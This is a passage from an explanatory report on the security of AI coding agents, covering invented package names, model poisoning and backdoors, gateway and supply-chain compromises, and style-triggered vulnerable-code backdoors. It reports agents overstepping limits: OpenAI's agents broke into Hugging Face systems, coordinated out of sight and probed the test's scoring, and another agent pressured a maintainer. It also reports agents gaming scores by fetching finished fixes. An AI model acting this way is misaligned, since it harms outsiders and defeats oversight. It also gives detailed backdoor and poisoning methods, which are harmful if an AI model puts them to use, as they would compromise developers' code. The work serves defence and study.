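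That is very weak evidence that the code was safe. The scanner looks for seven dangerous patterns in Python, and SQL injection isn't among them, so the shop's injectable query would get a perfect security score. Each pattern it finds lowers the score by one seventh, so a program with one dangerous call scores about 0.86 and still passes the 0.80 threshold. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold is lenient and that three agents are too few for a conclusive test.

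The formula also gives high scores to agents that often fail. The evaluation used n = 8 and k = 5, so an agent that wrote safe, working code in only four of its eight runs would get the full score of 1, because any five runs must include at least one good one. An agent with only one good run in eight would still get 0.625. A developer usually runs an agent once and uses the result, so the share of runs that produce safe, working code would be more informative.

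*Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala) examined 4,022 pull requests made to real projects by agents including Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. It used two language models to look for "security smells", patterns that indicate a risk without proving a vulnerability. The models flagged 38.9% of the pull requests. Of the 8,701 smells, 82.3% concerned the software supply chain. Most of these were installations or build steps that did not specify the exact version of external software, so the same instruction could fetch different code later.

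This problem is much milder than an injectable query, and 38.9% is not the share of pull requests that an attacker could exploit. The study also didn't compare these pull requests with ones written by people, so the figure isn't evidence that agents are more careless than people.

The researchers checked the model judges against their own labels for 376 changes. Precision was 0.908 and recall was 0.775, so about 9% of the flags were wrong and the judges missed roughly 22% of the smells that people found. The judges also saw only lines added to high-risk files, such as build settings, server configurations and shell scripts. The study would not have covered the shop's query, which is in ordinary source code, or a change that removed a security check, because the judges didn't see deleted lines.

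A real flaw in an agent's pull request may not come from the agent. Sakib and colleagues found 74 genuine passwords or keys in these pull requests, and people had introduced 50 of them. Human reviewers and security tools flagged only 14 of the 74, and review was poor no matter who had introduced them. An investigator would have to check the project's history to see who added a suspicious line before blaming a model for it.

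### Invented package names

A code model generates package names one token at a time, like any other text, so it can produce a convincing name for a package that doesn't exist. `react-codeshift`, for example, combines the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Normally this is a nuisance, because the installation fails and someone corrects the name.

A package name that a model has made up becomes dangerous when an attacker registers it first. The attacker asks popular models many programming questions, collects the packages they suggest, and looks for a name that is missing from the public registry and that the registry's rules allow outsiders to claim. The attacker then uploads a malicious package under that name and waits for a model to suggest it to someone else. Installation now succeeds and runs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The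 attacker needs no access to the model or to the victim's project, and Jha and colleagues point out that an agent that runs commands may install the package without asking anyone.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of how often models name packages that do not exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. They collected package names from the install commands and asked each model which packages the code or the task required. They compared the names with lists from PyPI and npm, the main public registries for the two languages. The models named 2.23 million packages, counting repeats, and 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

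An attacker needs invented names that recur, and many do. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Always choosing the most probable token therefore doesn't eliminate the problem, since the invented name may be the model's most probable output.

The latest measurement is in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), which tested five newer models on the same prompts in April 2026. The rates below are from the paper's fourth version, dated November 2026.

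| Model | Invented names as a share of package mentions | Share of all responses with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, which is why it ranks last by one measure and first by the other. In 2024 the best of the 16 models, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, so the leading commercial models show no clear improvement. The large gap between commercial and open-weight models has closed, at least for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the new group.

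Part of that apparent progress may come from better counting. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.6–6.1%, but they relied on old registry lists and sometimes mistook correct code for an error, because the name in a Python import statement can differ from the package name (`import yaml` uses the package PyYAML). Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that a simple comparison with the PyPI registry also counts modules such as `os` and `json` as invented, because they come with Python and aren't in the registry. In tests on small open-weight models, this mistake raised the measured rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov checked for it and found no such cases in the new data, but the 21.7% from 2024 could be somewhat too high.

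Churilov also found 104 package names that all five models invented. A malicious package with one of these names could reach customers of several AI companies, although the registries' rules prevent outsiders from claiming some of these names.

So far, few people seem to be registering these names. Of the 2,282 invented names in the study, 25 appeared in a registry within about six months, and one of these carried malware. Churilov had accidentally left the list of shared names online during that time, which allowed a test of whether publication attracts attackers. One of the 104 published names appeared in a registry, compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% in each case. That is reassuring, but the study was too small to detect an increase to less than about 10%. The models also suggested at least 23 names whose packages had carried malware before the registries removed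 them.

People and agents do try to install packages that models invent. In 2024, the security researcher Bar Lanyado published an empty package under `huggingface-cli`, a name that models kept suggesting by mistake. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*. The same article describes PhantomRaven, a 2025 malware campaign whose package names Koi Security linked to slopsquatting. The security company Aikido found that the invented name `react-codeshift` had spread to 237 repositories through "skills", which are instruction files that agents follow. An Aikido researcher registered the name before an attacker did and saw real attempts to download it.

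Churilov's rates come from models answering without tools. An agent may do better because it can look up a package before installing it or react when the installation fails. Neither step helps once an attacker has registered the name. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names that small local models invented already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes of real ones. An agent that checks only whether a package exists would accept them. Jha and colleagues argue for also checking a package's age, origin and reputation.

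An attacker who had compromised a model could train it to suggest a malicious package directly, and that would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary mistake. A bad name that only one model produces would be weak evidence of tampering, because Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of invented package names were each produced by only one of the models they tested.

### Actions outside the assigned task

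Agents sometimes take actions that their developers never wanted, even when the underlying model is sound. Some of the agents that ported Bun discarded one another's work. This affected only Sumner's own project, but several incidents in 2026 involved outsiders.

In July 2026, OpenAI described a model built for long tasks that had posted to public GitHub against its instructions. Many coding agents must be allowed to post there to do their normal work, so the harness can't identify an unwanted post by the type of action alone. A post that exposes private material can be hard to undo. Jha and colleagues cite research on agent add-ons which found that leaked credentials often remained in copies of a project after the owner had removed them from the original.

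On 11–13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities at the time, not using them for development work. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be to find out how the test's scoring worked.

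The agents were already in a hacking test, so a software team can't use the incident to estimate how often an agent fixing bugs would attack another company. But the Qwen Team's agents, whose task was ordinary programming, had also raised their score in an unintended way, by fetching finished fixes from GitHub.

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on 122 test runs. In these tests, an agent pressured a real open-source maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes a project accepts. An agent that can send messages can do this without breaking into anything. A sandbox that protects the developer's files would not protect the maintainer unless it also restricted the agent's access to outside services.

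## How the model behind an agent can be compromised

Many parties can handle a code model before a harness runs its tool calls. The company that develops it gathers the data, trains the model, and publishes the weights or serves them over the internet. Others may retrain the weights, repackage them or relay requests to them. An attacker can strike at any of these points, but the access they need and the number of people they reach vary widely.

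### Public text and code gathered for pretraining

More people can influence pretraining than any other stage, because anyone can put a page on the web or a project on GitHub. An attacker doesn't need access to the AI company's systems, but can't be sure that their text will be collected and pass the filters.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments posted on other people's websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text in many training sets. They then simulated the planting of comments, without posting anything to live sites, and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering steps of a real training pipeline. The estimate is a product of three probabilities:

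P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set. If they tried only pages with comments, the probability would rise to about 4% and the number would fall to about 6,300. Both figures assume that every site accepts the comment, but moderators and spam filters would remove some. Code repositories also go through different filters from web pages, so the estimate doesn't apply to projects on GitHub.

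Some ways of getting text into a training set almost never work. Automated advertisements are one example, according to Graf and colleagues, because the crawler's extracted text doesn't include the ad text.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The other half used only the two smallest sizes and trained on half or twice as many tokens per weight. The researchers mixed 100,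 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

The payload was gibberish. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in random tokens, so that the model would learn to write nonsense after the trigger. To measure this, the researchers used perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))),

where T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as unpredictable, on average, as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

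The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the training data. A second payload, which switched the model's language from English to German, showed the same pattern in a model with 6.9 billion weights. Further training on clean data slowly weakened that backdoor.

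Making a model produce gibberish is much easier than making it write a security flaw, because almost any random output counts as success, whatever the user asked for. To plant the injectable query in the shop's search page, a model would have to recognise that the task involves a database, write code that works and passes the tests, and put the flaw in the right line of a project it has never seen. This behaviour would also have to survive fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which Souly and colleagues did not test. They leave open whether complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, limits the result to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

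In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the models' pretraining data, then used clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn each model into a command-line agent. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. Because the attacker can rewrite that script at any time, the attack can change even though the command in the model's weights is fixed.

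The backdoor survived the training on clean data. In the most effective version, the trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, so the victim's own request could set it off. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the final agent produced the payload for 13.1% of test prompts when the model had 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% when it had 1.7 billion and 92.7% when it had 4 billion. Without the trigger, the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of samples, and the agent's performance on ordinary tests did not differ meaningfully from that of a clean model.

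Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the payload appeared even once, so these success rates are higher than the rates for a single run. If every prompt were equally susceptible, an average success rate of only 8% per run could produce the 92.7%. The measure makes sense for an attacker who gets many chances, but it is a poor guide to the risk in one session.

The attack also needed a lot of poisoned data, since a rate of 0.1% amounted to roughly 500,000 short documents. Hu and colleagues tried lower rates with a rarer trigger that the attacker has to place in the agent's context. The success rate fell from 20.0% at the full rate to 1.4% with 2,500 documents, though each result came from a single training run. Those 2,500 documents were ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish, yet the backdoor barely worked, so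 250 should not be taken as the number of documents needed to backdoor a coding agent.

The content of the documents also made a large difference. Imitation transcripts, in which an assistant sees the trigger and issues the command, had a success rate of 3.2% in a model with 4 billion weights. The 92.7% rate came from documents that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary technical prose. A filter for fake conversations would miss these documents.

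It isn't clear whether much larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often on larger models, and they expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found something closer to the opposite when the payload was a preference for one brand over another. Clean fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million weights and under 15% in one with 709 million. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity changes during training as well as with size. None of these experiments planted flaws tailored to the code that an agent is editing.

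### Fine-tuning data

An attacker who can reach the fine-tuning data has fewer filters to get past and a much smaller dataset to influence. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack worked about equally well with 1,000 clean examples and with 100,000, so adding clean data is a poor defence. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

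An attacker who poisons fine-tuning data might be a contractor who writes examples or the publisher of a public dataset. Hu and colleagues assume that this data is usually private and safe. That may be true of a large AI company, but a small firm that fine-tunes a model on its own repositories also trains it on whatever outsiders have contributed to them. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practical feasibility of this attack less than that of pretraining poisoning. Only users of the fine-tuned model are at risk, which could mean the staff of one company or everyone who uses a popular product.

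### Retrained checkpoints on model hubs

The attacker can avoid other people's filters by doing the fine-tuning themselves. They train a backdoor into a good open-weight model and publish the new checkpoint on a model hub such as Hugging Face. Syros and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, and in the scenario Tran and colleagues describe, the attacker also advertises the model as secure.

Releasing a backdoored checkpoint costs far less than poisoning a pretraining corpus and is much more likely to work, but the attacker needs someone to choose the checkpoint. The best way to persuade users is to improve the model's performance, which they can verify for themselves. Anyone who retrains or compresses the checkpoint and releases it under a new name may pass on the backdoor.

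Users can't read a model's weights the way they read source code, and Syros and colleagues point out that no established procedure certifies a downloaded checkpoint as free of backdoors. The evidence that a backdoored model can compromise an agent comes from models that researchers poisoned themselves.

### Code and templates in the model's files

A checkpoint on a hub is usually a folder containing the model's weights, which take up most of the space, along with settings, the tokenizer's vocabulary and often a chat template. The template arranges the instructions, messages and tool results into the single sequence of tokens that the model reads. Some folders also include Python code that the user's computer runs to load the model.

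An attacker can use these files in two ways that require no training. The first is to include malicious loading code, which runs with the user's privileges before the model produces any tokens. The second is to put instructions in a weight file, since loading some older formats can execute them. The newer safetensors format avoids this second risk by storing only numbers and their descriptions.

An attacker can instead alter the chat template so that it adds an instruction to every conversation, or only to those that contain a chosen word. The weights would be unchanged, so the model would behave normally if an investigator loaded them into a program with its own template.

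*Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (2024), a survey of the language-model supply chain, cites research that found nine malicious dataset-loading scripts on the Hugging Face hub. These scripts mainly threatened people who train models. But an attacker who stole a password from one of those people might be able to change the model itself, which could affect everyone who uses it.

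### Gateways between the agent and the model

Many agents send their requests through a gateway, also called a router, instead of directly to the model's provider. The gateway offers models from several companies through one address and handles accounts, payment and failures. It has to read each request to forward it. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, the complete prompt, response and tool calls exist there in readable form. Encryption protects the connections on either side of the gateway but does not protect the data from the gateway's operator.

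A dishonest operator of a service between the agent and the model provider can replace a tool call on its way back to the agent. The provider's model may be sound, and the provider's records would contain a harmless answer. For the developer whose harness executes the altered call, the result is the same as if the model had a backdoor.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement of 428 API routers in which 9 injected malicious tool calls and 18 misused credentials that passed through them. Those 9 are about 2% of the routers tested, but their share of the traffic may be much higher or lower.

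Fu and colleagues then tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode on 400 maliciously altered responses. Without extra protection, none of the agents stopped any of the attacks. A list of permitted commands and a review by a second model both helped, but neither solved the problem. A person who approves each command would have a better chance of catching an attack, but a gateway can also rewrite the explanation next to the command to match it.

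### The LiteLLM compromise

Even an honest operator's gateway can become dangerous if someone tampers with its software. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway that companies can run themselves and that developers also install as a Python package. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI.

LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the company's automatic build pipeline ran Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities, without pinning it to a specific version. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and it could read the long-lived passwords for publishing releases because every step of the pipeline shared the environment that held them. The attackers then uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. They never changed LiteLLM's main source code, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

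The malicious versions searched for passwords, SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that both versions had malicious code in the gateway's server program. The second version also contained a file that ran whenever any Python program started on the machine.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how a plugin in the code editor Cursor installed a compromised version of LiteLLM as an indirect dependency. A bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. An engineer used Claude Code to help find the cause, and FutureSearch reported the package to PyPI.

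LiteLLM says that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's longer period seems more plausible, because that many downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, well above the usual rate of about 1,700 for all versions together. LiteLLM itself advises anyone who installed the package without a fixed version between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems.

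The official container image, a ready-made copy of the gateway with fixed dependency versions, was unaffected. The LiteLLM installations at risk were those that fetched the latest version, which PyPI estimates at 40–50% of the total.

The malware stole credentials, and neither LiteLLM nor FutureSearch reports that it altered a model's answers. But the attackers had code inside a program that handles complete prompts and tool calls, so they could presumably have changed those.

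### Insiders and intruders at the AI company

Someone with enough access inside an AI company could add examples to the fine-tuning data, change how reinforcement learning scores the model's attempts, or replace the checkpoint the company serves. An intruder with an employee's credentials could do the same. Every user would then receive a compromised model from a genuine, trusted source.

It isn't publicly known whether anyone has done this to a commercial coding model. The LiteLLM attack suggests how an outsider might get the access to do it, since model training also depends on outside packages and automated pipelines. A scanner that can read a release password at one company could read the key to a checkpoint store at another.

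Model hubs are another target. As described earlier, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. An intruder with write access to a hub could replace a popular checkpoint without breaching the systems of the company that made it.

### From one model to the next

AI companies use existing models to write training data and the software that trains new models. A compromised model could therefore affect its successors.

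Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the classic version of this problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run, and is itself a program that an earlier compiler translated. Thompson showed how to make two alterations to a compiler. The first made it add a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. The second made it add both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read that code would find it clean, but using the altered compiler to compile it would produce another compiler that contained the attack.

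Generated training data copies a backdoor less exactly, because most of the examples a backdoored model writes are clean. Suppose the model writes a million examples, the trigger occurs in one task in 10,000, and the payload follows 85% of the time. The new training set would contain about 85 poisoned examples, fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. If the trigger occurred in one task in 1,000, there would be about 850. The comparison is rough because those experiments used a different payload, but a backdoor with a more common trigger has a better chance of spreading.

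The company's checks also affect which payloads get through. If it keeps only examples that pass functional tests, it will discard many whose payload deletes files but keep the shop's injectable query, which passes those tests.

Some evidence supports individual steps of Thompson's loop, in which a backdoored code model produces a successor with the same backdoor, but it does not establish the full loop. Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned text, as some companies do to improve their data. The rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents also stated their message as ordinary claims, so rewriting might not remove them either, though neither team tested that. Cloud and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), found that a model could pass on a preference to another model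 through seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. They did not see the effect when the two models had different base models.

AI-written training code is closer to Thompson's compiler, because a computer executes it exactly as written. A compromised agent could weaken a data filter or add a few hundred examples while preparing the training data. Unlike Thompson's alteration, this change would have to appear in readable code at least the first time, so a reviewer might catch it.

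Compilers also have a defence that models lack. In 2005, David A. Wheeler proposed building the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, using the result to build that source again, and comparing the output with the suspect program. Under the right conditions, the two should match bit for bit. Two language models trained by different routes never match bit for bit, so a difference between them doesn't show that either has a backdoor. Even so, having an unrelated model generate or check the data makes it less likely that one backdoor affects every stage.

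### What hashes, signatures and provenance records prove

A cryptographic hash is a short number calculated from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash, and changing a single weight in a checkpoint changes it completely. Nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same SHA-256 hash. If the hash of a downloaded checkpoint matches the one its publisher announced, the user has the file that the publisher hashed.

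A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file, because only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature. A provenance record describes how the file was made, including the source code used and the automated process that built it. A signature on this record shows that the named system produced it and that nobody has changed it since.

The LiteLLM case shows the limits of each method. A user who checked a malicious package against the hash on PyPI would have found a match, because the attackers had uploaded that file themselves. A project that had recorded the hash of an earlier version would have been safe, because its installer would have kept to that version. Checking provenance could also have alerted users, since FutureSearch noticed that the new package had no matching release on GitHub. PyPI recommends a publishing method that replaces long-lived passwords with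 short-lived ones and attaches a record of the release process, so users can spot a release that bypassed that process. LiteLLM has since begun signing its container images.

These tools are less informative for models. After the attack, LiteLLM compared earlier packages with the matching source code on GitHub. A user can't do the same with a checkpoint, because its equivalent of source code is the training data and the whole training process. Many AI companies don't publish the data, and repeating the training would cost too much.

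An attacker who publishes a backdoored checkpoint can sign it with their own key, and the signature will be valid. An honest company can do everything right and still sign a backdoored model if the pretraining data was poisoned. The hashes would match and the provenance record would be accurate. If an investigator later discovered a poisoned dataset, they could use a record of the datasets behind each model to identify which models need attention.

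A hash also covers only the files it was computed from. If the publisher hashes only the weights, a user who checks the hash won't detect an altered chat template. When a company serves a model over the internet, the user has no file to hash and has to trust the company about which weights are running.

### Open-weight and closed models

Open-weight models carry an extra risk because anyone can retrain them and publish the result. This is mainly a reason to distrust unknown publishers. If a checkpoint comes from its original developer and its hash matches, no later attacker has modified it. Its users can also keep the same version for years, test it privately, examine its weights and run it on their own machines without a gateway.

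With a closed model, outsiders can't alter and redistribute the weights, and the company can monitor the model and replace it for all users at once. But an insider who compromised the model would also affect all of them. Customers can't inspect the weights and may not learn when the company changes them, so they have to trust the company's internal security.

Open-weight and closed models both learn from public data, so poisoned pretraining data threatens both. Gateways also serve both kinds. Hu and colleagues used the architecture of Qwen3, an open-weight family, but trained their models from scratch, so their result is not evidence that the published Qwen models are compromised. A team choosing a model can judge its risk better from who trained it and how it reaches the agent than from whether its weights are open.

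### The routes compared

| Route | What the attacker must control | Who is exposed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pretraining data | Enough pages or repositories to survive filtering | Users of the model and of models derived from it | Experiments on models of up to 13 billion weights, with simulated planting of comments |
| Fine-tuning data | Some of the examples, as a contractor or dataset publisher | Users of the fine-tuned model | Experiments on an open-weight and a closed model |
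| Retrained checkpoint | The fine-tuning process and an account on a hub | People who download the checkpoint or a version built from it | Experiments by Syros and colleagues and by Tran and colleagues |
| Code or templates in the files | Loading code or the chat template | People who load the files, and users of that copy | Nine malicious dataset-loading scripts on Hugging Face |
| Gateway | The gateway or the software it runs | Everyone whose requests pass through it | Malicious tool calls from 9 of 428 routers; stolen credentials in the LiteLLM attack |
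| Insider or intruder | Access to training, storage or serving systems | All users of the model | No publicly known case for a commercial coding model; the theft of LiteLLM's release passwords is a partial parallel |
| An earlier model | A model that writes data or training code for a new one | Users of the new model | Experiments on single steps, such as poison surviving a rewrite |

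## Models poisoned to write vulnerable code

A compromised code model can do harm without running any commands, by writing a flaw into someone's program that the attacker can exploit once the program is released. Research on this attack began with autocomplete, well before coding agents appeared. The first attacks changed one word of a suggestion, and later ones planted flaws in whole functions.

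### Early attacks on autocomplete

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, poisoned two autocomplete models, one of them based on OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. They trained the models to suggest insecure options at selected points where the programmer has to make a security decision. One was ECB, an encryption mode that turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of ciphertext, so patterns in the data remain visible. Another was an obsolete version of the protocol that protects web connections.

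The researchers could also aim the attack at one project. They looked for text that appeared in most of the project's files and almost nowhere else, such as an import of the project's own module or a comment with its name. In the poisoned training data, files with this text used ECB, and matching files without it used a safer mode. At one line of the small program basicRAT, poisoning raised the model's probability of suggesting ECB from 3.8% to 100%. In files from other projects, the average probability fell from 5.2% to 0.7%, although the test had only four such files. The model's accuracy on ordinary completions dropped by one percentage point.

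This method leaves the insecure code visible in the training data, where a scanner can detect it. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) ran the scanner Semgrep on files poisoned this way with one type of flaw, and it flagged every file. They then moved the insecure code into docstrings, the explanatory notes inside Python functions. Scanners usually skip these notes, but a model learns from them as it does from any other text.

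A filter could still search the docstrings for the insecure code, so a second version of the attack left out the code's most suspicious word. The model was trained on many copies of the example, each with a random word in the gap and the same word earlier in the text. It learned to copy the earlier word into the gap. When the earlier word in a victim's file is the one left out of the insecure code, the model completes it, despite never being trained on the complete code. For one flaw in web applications, more than 98% of the relevant files already contained the necessary word in an import statement.

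Aghakhani and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least one of several suggestions for a prompt contained the flaw. The figures below are averages over four flaws, for a model with 350 million weights when 0.2% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned.

| Where the poison was | Flaw in at least one of 10 suggestions | Flaw in at least one of 50 suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 41.9% | 56.9% |
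| Docstrings | 41.3% | 54.6% |
| Docstrings, with a word missing | 20.4% | 38.5% |

Hiding the poison in docstrings barely reduced the attack's success. The success rate rose from 41% with 10 suggestions per prompt to 55% with 50. It would have reached about 93% if every prompt had been equally susceptible, so the model must have written the flaw readily for some prompts and almost never for others. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk to a particular project.

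Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, went back to putting the poison in working code, but disguised it. They had GPT-4 rewrite insecure code so that it stayed vulnerable but neither conventional scanners nor language models used as detectors recognised the flaw. The disguise also hides the flaw from a programmer who scans the poisoned model's suggestions.

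### Formatting as a trigger

Programmers can lay out the same code in many ways. These two versions of an instruction do exactly the same thing:

```
rows = find_customers(name, city,
                      limit=50)
```

```
rows = find_customers(
    name,
    city,
    limit=50,
)
```

Teams usually agree on one code layout and use a program called a formatter, such as Black or Yapf for Python, to apply it to every file. Tran and colleagues reviewed the contribution rules of the 100 most popular Python projects on GitHub, leaving out those with no code or no outside contributors, and found that 68% enforced a code style.

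In *Poison with Style*, the trigger is one of these styles. When an editor requests a completion from a model, it sends the surrounding code, including its formatting. If the online shop's developers use the formatter that the attacker has chosen, nearly all their prompts contain the trigger without anyone adding it. In the paper's example, a developer, Alice, downloads a model advertised for good Python completions and uses it with the Yapf formatter. The model leaves out a check on the data from her sign-up form, so anyone who knows about the flaw can later crash her application.

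Tran and colleagues contrast this with earlier attacks, which they say need an attacker who can insert a trigger into the developer's prompt. That description doesn't fit all the earlier work, because Schuster and colleagues also relied on text already in the victim's files, and their attacker had no access to the model's input. Tran and colleagues also say that attack fired whenever a program used encryption, which is true only of its untargeted version.

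The triggers differ mainly in whom they affect. A backdoor triggered by a project's own module name affects only that project, which the attacker has to select in advance, while one triggered by a formatting style affects everyone who uses the same formatter. But such a common trigger also makes the backdoor easier to notice, because it is always active for a team that uses the style, and the flaws would turn up in the team's daily work. The attacker has to hope that the people who evaluate the model format their test code differently.

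### The objective and the two training stages

Tran and colleagues write the attacker's aim as a sum of two probabilities, which training should make as large as possible:

Pr[d(m(P), v) = 1 | c ∈ C_s] + Pr[d(m(P), v) = 0 | c ∉ C_s].

Here P is a prompt that contains the developer's code c, and m(P) is the code the model writes in reply. C_s is the set of all code in the trigger style s. The detector d gives 1 if it finds the flaw v and 0 if it doesn't. The first term is the attack success rate, and the second is 1 minus the false-trigger rate.

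A model whose code is unaffected by formatting always scores 1, whether it writes the flaw in 10% of cases (0.10 + 0.90) or 60% (0.60 + 0.40). A perfect backdoor would score 2. The amount above 1 is how much the formatting changes how often the model writes the flaw.

Tran and colleagues had difficulty getting enough vulnerable code to train on. They scanned 6 million real Python scripts and fine-tuned a model on the vulnerable ones. This raised the rate of poor input checking (CWE-20) from 3.4% to 38.2%, but the rate of script injection into web pages (CWE-79) only rose from 0.5% to 2.3%. They found too few examples of command injection (CWE-78) to try it. So they had a model write about 120,000 short programs for invented uses in healthcare, finance and other fields, and sorted these with CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding security flaws in source code.

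The training had two stages. The model first completed functions in about 100,000 real scripts, each formatted in one of five styles, so that it learned to tell the styles apart. It then learned from pairs of examples in which the correct answer was a vulnerable function if the surrounding code was in the trigger style, and a secure one if the code was unformatted.

When Tran and colleagues mixed all the data into one stage, a smaller model learned nothing harmful, and its rate for CWE-20 stayed at 3.3%. But the model learned most of the backdoor from the second stage alone, with a success rate of 87.7% on real scripts related to CWE-20, compared with 90.9% for both stages. The first stage mattered more for SQL injection (CWE-89), where it raised the rate from 21.1% to 35.3%.

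The poisoned model is trained to write a sentence stating whether the input is in the trigger style before it writes any code. The attacker supplies a prompt template with the model, and the editor shows the developer only the code. Defenders who logged the model's complete output would see the sentence, but it reads like harmless reasoning and might not alarm them.

### Results on generated and real code

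The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which Tran and colleagues describe as the best open code model in May 2025. They trained a separate poisoned copy of the model for each of five flaws, then tested each copy by having it write the one function missing from a Python script. The test scripts were of three kinds: generated scripts like those in the training data, real scripts related to the flaw (such as ones that send users' input to a database), and 1,000 real scripts chosen at random.

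The table shows how often the completed script contained the flaw according to CodeQL. The figures in brackets are for the original model.

| Flaw | Generated scripts, trigger | Related real scripts, trigger | Random real scripts, trigger | Related real scripts, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor input checking (CWE-20) | 94.9% (1.9%) | 90.9% (3.4%) | 46.8% (0.3%) | 5.8% (3.4%) |
| Access to files outside a folder (CWE-22) | 87.6% (15.7%) | 64.8% (3.5%) | 29.8% (0.3%) | 5.4% (5.2%) |
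| Command injection (CWE-78) | 93.0% (16.9%) | 80.9% (0.0%) | 30.8% (0.0%) | 3.6% (0.0%) |
| Script injection (CWE-79) | 94.1% (15.6%) | 95.2% (0.3%) | 83.2% (0.0%) | 9.5% (1.2%) |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 67.2% (10.4%) | 35.3% (4.2%) | 1.0% (0.0%) | 1.1% (3.0%) |

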